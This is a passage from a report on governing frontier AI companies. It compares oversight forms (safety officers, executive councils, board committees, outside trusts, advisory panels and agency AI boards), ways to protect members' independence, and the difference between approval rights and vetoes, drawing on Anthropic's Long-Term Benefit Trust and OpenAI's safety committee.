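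The officer approves decisions on training and release that depend on the company's risk assessments, and checks major contracts against the policy. The officer also makes sure the work has enough staff and money, receives reports of possible breaches, and interprets the policy where its wording is unclear. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The officer and the chief executive read the draft and colleagues' criticisms of it, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is good enough and on any release plans that follow from it. They normally inform the board afterwards.

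This form is the fastest because two people who already know the models can decide in an afternoon. It is also cheap, so it is a sensible first step for a small company.

The obvious weakness is that the officer is an employee. The policy does not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If both must approve a release, the officer can block it by refusing, but this does little good if the chief executive can then find a new officer. According to the website AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, took the job in 2024. A founder understands the technology and is hard to bully, but also has a large personal stake in the company's success. Under the European code's recommended pattern, the executive who monitors risk may not also run research, which would probably rule out a chief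 science officer.

Anthropic has some checks on the officer. At least one director receives any complaint about the officer's own conduct, and the board must approve changes to the policy. About once a year, an outside reviewer examines whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were wise. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside trust that can appoint directors, must also approve the risk report.

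These checks do not remove the problem that the person who enforces the policy also helps to rewrite it. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that a 2024 review found several lapses. The company had finished one round of tests three days past its three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and lengthened the interval between rounds to six months. It deserves credit for publishing the lapses, and the longer interval may have been right, because rushing makes tests worse. But a company that extends a deadline after missing it should expect outsiders to ask who else had to approve the change.

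### An internal council of executives

A council brings together senior people from several departments, so it can catch problems that a single officer would miss. Google relies heavily on councils. In April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described an AGI Safety Council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg, that studies the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) and recommends safety measures. It works with the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal review group co-chaired by the chief operating officer. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) explained that this second council monitors new risks, reviews ethics and safety assessments, and puts protective measures in place.

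Google (2026) lists two more bodies. The AGI Futures Council consists of Google's senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. The Launch Review forum approves model releases, so anyone judging Google's arrangements should examine that forum most closely.

That is hard to do from outside. According to a summary by the website ConductAtlas, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before Google releases a model widely. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. But a GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the April 2026 version of the framework does not explain who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The public therefore does not know whether a senior executive can overrule the body that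 approves a release.

Management can also reorganise the people a council depends on. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some inside Google worried that the team would become less independent and less able to find risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the team would lose access. The team may do equally good work there, but an internal body has no legal means of refusing such a move.

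Two companies can share a council. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, when OpenAI was developing its models on Microsoft's computers. In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the companies had agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold would go to the board for review before its first release.

One advantage of a shared board over a purely internal one is that each company has some reason to catch the other's mistakes. But Microsoft and OpenAI both wanted to launch products, and their joint board could review only what they submitted. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of GPT-4, without the board's prior review. The public learned of this in 2024 from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Microsoft first denied his account and then confirmed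 it. Requiring a recorded approval before any new model reached outside users might have prevented the lapse, provided that the engineers running the test could not switch the model on without that record.

It is unclear whether the joint board still operates. The companies' joint statement on a new phase of their partnership, published by Microsoft (2025), mentions a "shared commitment to safety" but not a joint body. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) contains the company's own provisions on deployment decisions and oversight. Partners who set up a shared council should agree in advance on who will take over its reviews if their partnership weakens.

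### A board committee

A committee of directors knows less than an internal council, but it has a much stronger legal position. Delaware law lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee, so a safety committee can have the authority to direct the chief executive. An officer or a council has that authority only if someone above the chief executive grants it.

Committees often meet quarterly, but directors can arrange a call within a day if a release depends on it. They are more likely to struggle with the technical questions, and with finding out that there is something to discuss, than with meeting quickly. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could help by reporting directly to the directors, ideally to a dedicated risk committee. An officer could do the same.

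OpenAI announced an arrangement of this kind in December 2023. An internal advisory group would review safety reports and send them to both the executives, who would make the decision, and the board, which could reverse it (*OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, The Star, 2023). Sending the reports to both groups at once is a good idea because the directors then don't depend on the executives' summary. OpenAI later gave much of the board's role to its Safety and Security Committee.

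A committee is only as independent as the board that created it. The full board can usually replace the committee's members or rewrite its charter, and whoever controls the shareholder vote can replace the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so a safety committee there could delay his decisions but probably couldn't block them permanently. Outsiders should not rely much on the committee's formal powers in such a company.

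### An outside trust or foundation

A trust or foundation is a separate legal entity, so the company's directors can't simply dissolve it. It can influence the company by holding shares or a right to appoint directors, as OpenAI's nonprofit parent and Anthropic's trust do. Alternatively, the company can agree by contract to follow an outside body's decisions.

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known example of the contract version. Schuett and colleagues describe its structure as of 2023. Meta funds a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a company that contracts with the board's members. Meta appoints the trustees, who manage that company and appoint the members. The board then had 22 part-time members and an annual budget of $20 million. Because Meta pays in advance, it can't respond to an unwelcome ruling by cutting next month's budget, although it will eventually have to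 decide whether to put in more.

The Oversight Board rules on whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts on its social networks. Meta must carry out these rulings unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules, but Meta may decline. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board complained in April that Meta had announced the changes hastily and without its usual procedure. It had no power over these changes, even though they affected millions of posts. It also has no say in whether Meta releases an AI model.

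A frontier developer could adapt this structure by signing a contract not to release any model above a risk threshold until an outside body approves it. That body would have to work much faster than Meta's Oversight Board, which allows itself up to 90 days for an ordinary case. Gomez and colleagues estimated that major model releases are only about 110 days apart. The board can decide urgent cases within days, so a faster procedure is possible, but a model takes far longer to assess than a post.

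Schuett and colleagues also point out that even a binding contract cannot force a developer to comply, and that at worst the developer is liable for breaking it. A developer that expects to earn billions from a launch might decide to break the contract and pay damages. The contract should therefore set a penalty large enough to deter this and require the developer to publicly announce any release made without approval.

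A trust that appoints directors avoids this problem because it does not need to sue anyone. But its power takes effect slowly, and by the time it has replaced directors who ignored a warning, customers may have been using the model for months. Anthropic has tried to add a more direct power by requiring its trust's approval for some risk reports. This requirement is in a policy that the company's board can amend, so it gives less protection than a contract would.

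### An advisory panel of outsiders

Companies like advisory panels because the panels let them bring in respected outsiders without giving up any control. Outsiders can see risks that employees have stopped noticing, and may be more willing to speak up. But the company can ignore their advice, and two well-known panels have collapsed.

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. The eight members were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. They could advise Google on difficult questions about AI but could not make decisions. Employees immediately petitioned against the choice of members, particularly Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google closed the council about a week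 after announcing it, before it had met.

Schuett and colleagues conclude that a company should leave the first appointments to people with enough time and expertise, perhaps a special committee like the one Meta used. That might have prevented the bad start of Google's council, but the council would still have had nothing to do. When a dispute begins, few people defend a panel with no powers and no record of useful advice. The councils that Google describes today draw on its own managers and Alphabet's directors, so the company has largely replaced an outside panel with internal review.

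Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more serious panel. Its AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board had 11 members, who met formally twice a year and talked to the company in between. Axon paid each of them $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting. Staff at the Policing Project, a policing research centre at New York University, helped with research and drafted reports. The panel could only advise, but for several years Axon listened. In 2019, it accepted the panel's advice not to put facial recognition on its body cameras.

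A majority of the panel advised Axon against a small trial of Taser-equipped drones for police. In 2022, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. It had not consulted the panel on this much larger project, and nine members resigned publicly.

The resignations led Axon to pause the project. Later that year, it set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council with 11 members in the United States and seven in Britain. The new council gives feedback on a limited number of products, with a focus on racial equity. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, which the old panel had persuaded the company to leave out. The technology had improved by then, and Axon may have had good reasons to try again, but the old panel was no longer there to examine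 them.

The Axon case suggests that advice can work while the company wants it, and that the strongest action an advisory panel's members can take is to resign publicly, which they can do only once. A company that is serious about a panel should promise to consult it before announcing any product in an agreed category, and to publish its reasons whenever it rejects the panel's advice.

West Midlands Police, in England, has come closer to this. In 2019, the force and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set up a data ethics committee. Its outside members review the force's data projects and can advise it to proceed, make changes or stop, but the chief constable decides. The committee publishes its minutes and many of the papers it receives.

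Publishing the committee's papers has made a difference. In 2020, they revealed a coding error in a system meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. Once the developers corrected it, the predictions were far less accurate than they had thought, and the system did not go into use. The committee didn't need a veto to make the problem public. A frontier developer could not publish everything, because some test results would help attackers, but it could publish the panel's recommendations and its own replies.

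The committee still depends on the people who created it. It sees the projects that the police force brings to it, and the police and crime commissioner helps run it. The British government announced in 2025 that it would abolish these commissioners in 2028, so someone else will then have to take over that role.

### A government agency's AI board

A government agency usually buys or adapts AI instead of training frontier models. It may have hundreds of systems across its offices, so its oversight body first has to find out what the agency uses. The US government combines a named officer with a council for this purpose. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), required every agency to have a chief AI officer within 60 days. This kept a structure that agencies already had. Brookings'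 *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that at least 57 agencies had appointed such officers by July 2024, under President Biden.

The largest agencies also had 90 days to convene an AI governance board, though they could use an existing body. A deputy secretary or an official of equivalent rank must chair the board, and the chief AI officer is the vice-chair. Members come from the offices responsible for technology, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy and civil rights, among others. The board can consult outside experts, but the memorandum does not require it to have outside members.

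The board coordinates and governs the agency's use of AI. Vought gives it no explicit veto, and most of the specific duties belong to the officer, including keeping a list of the agency's AI uses and setting up a process to identify the "high-impact" ones. A use is high-impact if the AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights or safety. Before using AI in this way, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum requirements.

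The officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but must explain in writing why meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and confirm every year that the waiver is still justified. The agency publishes a summary.

An outsider who wants to know whether the system works can start with public documents. Each agency must publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036, unless it states that it neither uses nor expects to use AI covered by the memorandum. Most must also publish an annual list of their AI uses. If a large agency lists many systems that affect people's benefits or liberty but classes few as high-impact, its board should be able to explain why. Private companies would benefit from copying the rules on waivers, because exceptions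 granted quietly can undo a good safety framework.

The main weakness is a lack of independence. Everyone on the board works for the agency, and the chief AI officer has to promote AI as well as control its risks. Under the three lines model, different people would normally do those two jobs. The rules also leave out national security systems, where some of the most dangerous uses are likely to be. And the documents can't show whether the officials who signed the assessments read them carefully.

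### Which form to choose

The choice should start with the decision the body will have to make. If a company needs someone to decide every week whether a test was adequate, it should appoint an officer. A company with several research groups may need a council to settle disagreements between them. If the body might have to stop the chief executive from releasing a model, it must be a board committee or an outside entity with enforceable legal rights.

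Most frontier developers will need more than one form, and should write down which body prevails when they disagree. For example, an officer could review each model and send the results to the board committee and the chief executive at the same time. If the founders worry that a future board will weaken the committee, they can give an outside trust the right to approve changes to the committee's charter. The company could also add an advisory panel for subjects on which it lacks expertise, provided that the panel's advice is published.

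| Form | Speed | Knowledge | Independence | Legal power | Choose it when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named officer | Hours | Very good | Low, because the officer is an employee | Only what company policy grants | Someone must make daily decisions, or the company is small |
| Internal council of executives | Days | Good across departments | Low, because management can reorganise it | Only what company policy grants | Several departments must agree on a release |
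| Board committee | Days if urgent, otherwise often quarterly | Depends on reports from inside | Moderate, and weak if one person controls the shareholder vote | Strong, if the board delegates it | The body may have to overrule the chief executive |
| Outside trust or foundation | Often weeks or months | Limited, unless it has a right to information | High, if its funding and appointments are secure | Strong within its contract or its right to appoint directors | The founders want a check that later directors cannot abolish |
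| Advisory panel of outsiders | Often months | Limited to what the company shares | Members can speak freely, but the company can dissolve the panel | None | The company wants criticism and will publish it |
| Government agency's AI board | Days to weeks | Good across offices | Low, because all members are officials | Set by government rules, with no explicit veto under M-25-21 | An agency uses many AI systems and must keep track of them |

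## Choosing members and protecting their independence

An oversight body with strong powers will still fail if its members have reasons to side with management. Members are independent when they have no such reasons, such as a job at the company, pay or shares from it, or the knowledge that management appointed them or could remove them. Nobody is perfectly independent, because someone has to choose the members and usually pay them, but a company can remove or weaken each of these ties. A frontier developer should probably remove shares first, since one successful launch can add more to the value of a member's shares than the member earns in fees over many years.

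### The ties and their remedies

A chief executive who picks the members will tend to pick people who already agree with the company's plans. The choice is better left to the independent directors or an outside trust. Management can comment on candidates but should not draw up the only list. Members who choose their own successors are independent of management, though they may keep choosing people like themselves.

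The rules for removing members matter more once they begin work. Members need fixed terms, and the rules should list the grounds for ending a term early, such as misconduct or incapacity. A member who hopes for a second term still has a reason to please whoever grants it. The European Central Bank avoids this by giving its executive board members non-renewable eight-year terms.

A company can also get rid of a member by changing who is eligible. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, has had an independent board to protect its social mission since Unilever bought the company in 2000. In December 2025, after years of public disputes, its new parent company, Magnum, introduced a nine-year term limit that forced out the board's chair. A nine-year limit is reasonable in itself, but a developer that wants to protect its oversight body should apply new limits only to future members.

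Pay should be a flat cash fee, fixed in advance, with no bonus linked to revenue or launches, so that members can vote for a delay without losing money. The fee has to be high enough to buy real working time but not so high that a member can't afford to lose it. Directors' pay at large American companies is a poor model. It typically exceeds $300,000 a year, and more than half of it is in shares because investors want directors to care about the share price.

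A ban on members owning shares in the developer they oversee should include options and any promise of future shares. It should also cover shares in rival developers, because a member who owns part of a competitor gains when the developer they oversee slows down.

Someone who sits on two boards, such as those of a nonprofit parent and its commercial arm, owes duties to both organisations and may find it hard to oppose a plan on one board after approving it on the other. The simplest remedy is to require most members to sit on only one of the boards. OpenAI's boards overlap heavily, although Stokel-Walker reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board.

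Friendship is harder to regulate because nobody can set a numerical limit on it. In the Blue Bell ice cream case, one director had risen to chief financial officer after the chief executive's father hired him, and the family had led a fundraising campaign that got a college building named after him. The Delaware Supreme Court held that, if these facts were true, he could not be trusted to decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive. A company can ask candidates about such ties and publish the answers. It can also limit how long members serve, since people who work together for a decade usually become friends. Britain's corporate governance code treats more than nine years on a board as a sign that a director may no longer be independent.

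Companies most easily overlook the conflict of interest created by a member's hope of future work or funding. A professor on the body may want a research grant, free computing time or a job for a student, and this can influence their judgment even if nobody at the company mentions it. Members should agree not to take money or a job from the company for a year or two after they leave the body, and should disclose what their university or employer receives from the company.

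### What the stock exchange tests measure

Under stock exchange rules, a listed company can count a director as independent only if its board decides that the director has no relationship with the company that would interfere with independent judgement. Certain ties automatically disqualify a director. The two main exchanges set similar limits.

| Tie | Nasdaq | New York Stock Exchange |
|---|---|---|
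| Job at the company | Employee within the past three years | Employee within the past three years |
| Pay other than board fees | More than $120,000 in any 12 months of the past three years | More than $120,000 in any 12 months of the past three years |
| Business with the director's own organisation | Payments above $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more, if the director is an executive, partner or controlling owner there | Payments above $1 million or 2% of the other company's revenue, whichever is more, if the director works there |
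| Shares in the company | No limit | No limit |
| Friendship | No fixed rule | No fixed rule |

Suppose a researcher left a listed developer four years ago, still owns $30 million of its shares and goes on holiday with its chief executive. None of the automatic rules excludes her. The board could decide that the friendship or the shares compromise her judgement, but its members are her colleagues. The exchanges wrote these rules mainly to protect shareholders from managers, and a director with a large shareholding is an advantage for that purpose.

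Congress set a stricter rule for audit committees in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud. Enron had paid one member of its audit committee $72,000 in one year for consulting. The Act bars members of a listed company's audit committee from accepting any consulting or advisory fee from the company. They also may not be affiliates, meaning people who control the company or are under common control with it. Regulators normally don't treat someone as an affiliate if they own 10% or less of the voting shares and are not an executive, so the researcher with $30 million in shares could probably sit on an audit committee too.

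The ban on fees is worth copying for a safety committee because it is simple and leaves no room for dispute. But the Act doesn't forbid donations to institutions that members run. Another member of Enron's audit committee ran a cancer centre that received large donations from Enron and its chairman. A developer should also ban committee members from owning its shares and limit gifts to their institutions.

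Nasdaq exempts a company from some of its independence rules if one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Such a "controlled company" doesn't need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations, but it still needs an independent audit committee. Anthropic qualifies as a controlled company, so its Nasdaq listing doesn't guarantee an independent board.

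### Protecting an employee who checks the employer

These tests don't work for a safety officer, who would fail them by being an employee. Two European laws instead accept that the employee depends on the company and restrict how the company may use that dependence.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations that process personal data to appoint a data protection officer. The employer may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and must have enough resources. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Germany goes further by allowing an employer that was required to appoint an officer to dismiss them only for a serious reason, which may be unrelated to data protection. The EU's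 Court of Justice accepted this rule in 2022.

Officers may have other duties, as long as they don't create a conflict of interest. In 2022, Berlin's data protection authority fined a subsidiary of an e-commerce group €525,000 because its officer also managed two companies whose data processing he was supposed to monitor. The European code applies the same principle to the executive who monitors AI risk.

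The Digital Services Act applies a similar idea to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must have a compliance department separate from its operations. The department's head is a senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body, usually its board, and can warn it about risks. The company may not remove the head without that body's prior approval.

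This last protection would work well at AI developers, with one change. A chief executive may sit on the board and influence its decision, so the safety officer's dismissal should need approval from the independent directors alone. A company could put that rule in the officer's employment contract and in its published safety framework. Neither European law can prevent less visible punishments, such as leaving the officer out of meetings or letting the officer's team shrink. The independent directors should therefore also set the officer's pay and budget, and meet privately with the officer several times a year.

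### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November public offering, says the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They may not own Anthropic shares directly, though they could hold a few through an index fund.

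The trust has five seats, one of them empty in October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June;
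- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October.

Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with" the company, so management can comment on its future overseers but apparently has no vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, so each needs the other trustees' support every year to stay. That is much safer than needing the chief executive's support, but longer terms would be better. Turnover has also been high. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar whose appointment Anthropic announced in January 2026, was not among the four trustees in October, and two of those four had served for less than six months when the company went public.

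The trust owns a single share, called Class T, which pays no dividends and lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. This power has no expiry date. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Apart from giving advice and approving some risk reports, they have to act through the directors they elect. One of these is Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who, according to Anthropic, has overseen the development and regulatory approval of more than 35 medicines. The ban on owning shares covers trustees, so anyone judging the board would need to check the directors' holdings separately.

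The seven founders control most other votes through a company that owns another special share, Class F. This share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

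Lichtenberg's figures suggest that the founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the founders with about 2% of the company, but they would keep a majority of the general vote. The pledges reduce their personal gain from a launch without reducing their control over it.

#### How a disputed release could pass

Suppose the board votes on whether to release a model that may be dangerous, and the three directors elected by the founders want to release it. A majority of the seven directors is four, so the release passes if just one of the four trust-elected directors joins them.

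If each of the four directors has a one-in-five chance of siding with management, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Real directors talk to each other, so their decisions are not fully independent. If the four always voted together, the chance would fall to 20%. If they decided independently but a release also needed the support of three of the four, it would fall to about 3%. These figures assume that the board gets to vote, but Anthropic's policy normally leaves release decisions to the chief executive and the safety officer.

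An empty seat weakens the trust's position. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, went through the board seat by seat on 7 October, before the share sale. The trust had filled only three of its four seats, because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others. Because the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, a release could have passed without the support of any director the trust had elected. A company that copies this structure should set a deadline for filling vacancies and take the tie-breaking vote away from the chief executive.

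#### Who can change the arrangement

The trust's power also depends on who can change its rules. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), which was written by lawyers who worked on the trust. The required majority was to grow as the trust gained power. The lawyers called the trust a "modest experiment", and it makes sense for an experiment to have a way to correct mistakes, but this one also lets enough shareholders take away the trustees' power.

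The share sale changed who those shareholders are. Anthropic has given its employees, apart from the founders, a class of shares that vote only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is fairly safe from outside investors but not when the whole company opposes it. OpenAI's board faced that situation in 2023, when it fired Sam Altman and the staff revolted.

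Kevin Frazier, the University of Texas scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of" the five trustees. That seems right. The trustees have no shares to lose if Anthropic's value falls, but they also risk little by never objecting to anything, because few outsiders would know whether they had asked hard questions.

The case for the trust is that every oversight body relies on its members' character, and this one at least removes the largest temptation, a stake in the company's profits. Anthropic argues that without that stake, the trustees are independent enough to weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders. If the founders leave, the trust will still elect most of the directors, while the founders' share will disappear.

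Some scholars like the trust for nearly the opposite reason. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a paper on AI companies' governance prefers Anthropic's model to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors can shut the trust down. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) refers in its title to the same worry, that a mission board will fight the company's owners. Investors may supply money more readily if they have the power to shut the trust down. But that power is a weakness for anyone relying on the trust to stop a dangerous release, because investors are most likely to use it when the trust costs them a lot of money.

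### Expertise against independence

Mowshowitz also complains that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its current members come from global health, foreign policy, economics and physics. They are accomplished and have no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety.

Conflicts of interest are common among qualified candidates, because most people who understand frontier models in detail learned about them at a developer, and developers pay their researchers heavily in shares. Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known safety researchers, led a team at OpenAI and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. In September 2026, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, is a professor who co-founded Gray Swan, a firm that tests the security of AI systems and whose natural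 customers are AI developers. Both are well qualified, and a rule strict enough to exclude everyone with such a history would leave very few people who could tell a good test from a poor one.

One remedy is to choose independent members and let them hire experts. Sarbanes-Oxley gives audit committees the power to hire their own advisers and requires the company to pay them. A safety committee with the same right could ask a specialist to read the test results for a new model and point out anything the testers missed. Adding this right is probably the cheapest way to improve an existing committee. But members still need to know enough to see when they need help and to judge the advice, and the adviser should not be seeking other work from the company.

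Mixed membership gives the committee access to expertise. US rules for boards that review government-funded medical research require at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no connection to the institution. A member with a conflict of interest may give the board information but may not take part in its review. Similarly, a developer could have its own researchers explain a model to the committee and then leave before the discussion. Members without technical training may defer to whoever sounds most confident, so at least one voting member should know enough to challenge the researchers.

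A cooling-off period makes former employees wait before they can join the oversight body. The three years used by stock exchanges is too long for this field. Someone who left a developer in December 2023 has never worked inside one on the models of 2026, and would be judging tests of abilities that hardly existed when they left. One year is a better compromise because it gives loyalties and friendships some time to fade while the person's knowledge is still useful.

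A waiting period doesn't remove a financial stake, so former employees should also sell their shares before they join. Selling is the most effective remedy for a financial tie, and the member's expertise is unaffected. It can be expensive for the member, who gives up future gains and may owe tax immediately. In private companies, it may also be impossible until the company arranges a sale. The US government lets officials who must sell shares postpone the tax if they reinvest the money in approved assets, but a company's safety overseers don't get this benefit. A developer could cover some of the cost with a fixed payment before the member starts, and should disclose the payment.

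For a board committee of five, a sensible mix would be three members who have never worked for a frontier developer and two recent practitioners who have sold their shares and waited a year. All five need to be directors for the committee to exercise the board's legal powers, so the board may need more seats. The committee should have a budget for advisers. If a decision affects a member's former team, that member should answer questions and then leave the room. The rules should name a substitute in advance so that two absences don't leave the committee unable to vote.

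## Deciding what the body may approve, change or stop

The most useful power a frontier developer can give an oversight body is the right to approve the release of the developer's most dangerous models, so that a release waits until the body says yes. A veto is weaker, because the release goes ahead unless the body acts in time. The best-known body with the power to halt a release is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Its chair has testified that it formally asked for delays twice, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's power.

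### Seven powers, from weakest to strongest

The last column of this table matters most when a body is busy, divided or slow.

| Power | What management must do | If the body does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Send reports, before or after a decision | The release goes ahead |
| To advise | Hear the advice | The release goes ahead |
| To demand an answer | Reply in writing, with reasons | The release goes ahead |
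| To require changes | Add a safeguard, repeat a test or limit who gets access | The release goes ahead unchanged |
| To veto | Stop when the body says no | The release goes ahead |
| To approve in advance | Wait until the body says yes | The release waits |
| To dismiss the chief executive | Work under someone else | The chief executive stays |

Being informed is a weak power, but a body needs it to use any other. The power to demand an answer is stronger than it looks. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can't order changes, but the transportation secretary must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted roughly four in five of its recommendations. A developer will think harder before rejecting a safety warning if it has to explain why in writing.

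An oversight body will probably need to require changes more often than it needs to stop a release. A body that can only block a model will hesitate to do so over one weak test. If it can require changes, it can have the developer repeat the test or release the model to a small group of customers first.

The table ranks powers by legal strength, not usefulness. A board will rarely dismiss a chief executive over one model, because the disruption would harm the company far more than a delay would.

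### The difference between an approval right and a veto

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June, but illness and travel leave its safety committee without a quorum until 15 June. If the committee has an approval right, the release waits two weeks. If it has only a veto, the model is released on 1 June and may have millions of users by the time the committee meets.

A late veto still has some value if the model runs on the company's own computers, because the company can switch the model off. It has almost none if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because nobody can recall the copies.

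An approval right also gives executives a reason to send good evidence early, because an incomplete file sent late on a Friday delays the release. Under a veto, the same file makes the release more likely to go through.

A charter may describe a power as an "approval right" when it is really a veto. If the committee's silence counts as consent after ten days, the committee has to object within that time to block a release. A veto is much stronger if the company may not release anything until the committee has met and seen the test results. Anyone judging such a body should check whether the company can go ahead if the committee never replies.

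### How OpenAI's committee began

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after the two leaders of its long-term safety team left. At first the committee could only advise the full board, and it had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would examine, was one of the four directors on the committee. Five senior technical employees, including the chief scientist, were also members.

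Zico Kolter joined the committee that summer, when OpenAI still listed Altman as a member. In September 2024, at the end of its review, the committee recommended becoming an independent board committee with authority to delay launches (Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*). Altman left, and Kolter became chair. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described a committee that oversees "major model releases" and can delay one "until safety concerns are resolved".

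The committee went from advising to holding a veto in four months, but the board that granted the veto could also have revoked it. A year later, two state attorneys general made revoking it much harder.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

The attorneys general had bargaining power because OpenAI's parent is a charity incorporated in Delaware with assets in California, and both states supervise charities. OpenAI needed both officials not to object before it could turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plans for a year with help from outside lawyers and a financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

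The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, and Delaware's statement of the next day contain very similar commitments. These matter most for the committee:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and not to the commercial arm.
- A contract between the two must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the commercial arm's actions on safety and security.
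- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On safety and security, the commercial arm's directors and the committee may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the commercial arm, but can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

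The power to halt a release even when the model scores below the thresholds is especially valuable, because management could otherwise answer any objection by pointing to a passing score. The committee can stop a model that scored just below a threshold if it thinks the testers stopped too early.

The rule about the mission is also stronger than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance the mission against profit. Under the rule, directors can't argue that shareholders would lose money. But the rule doesn't require caution, because a director could sincerely argue that a fast release serves OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

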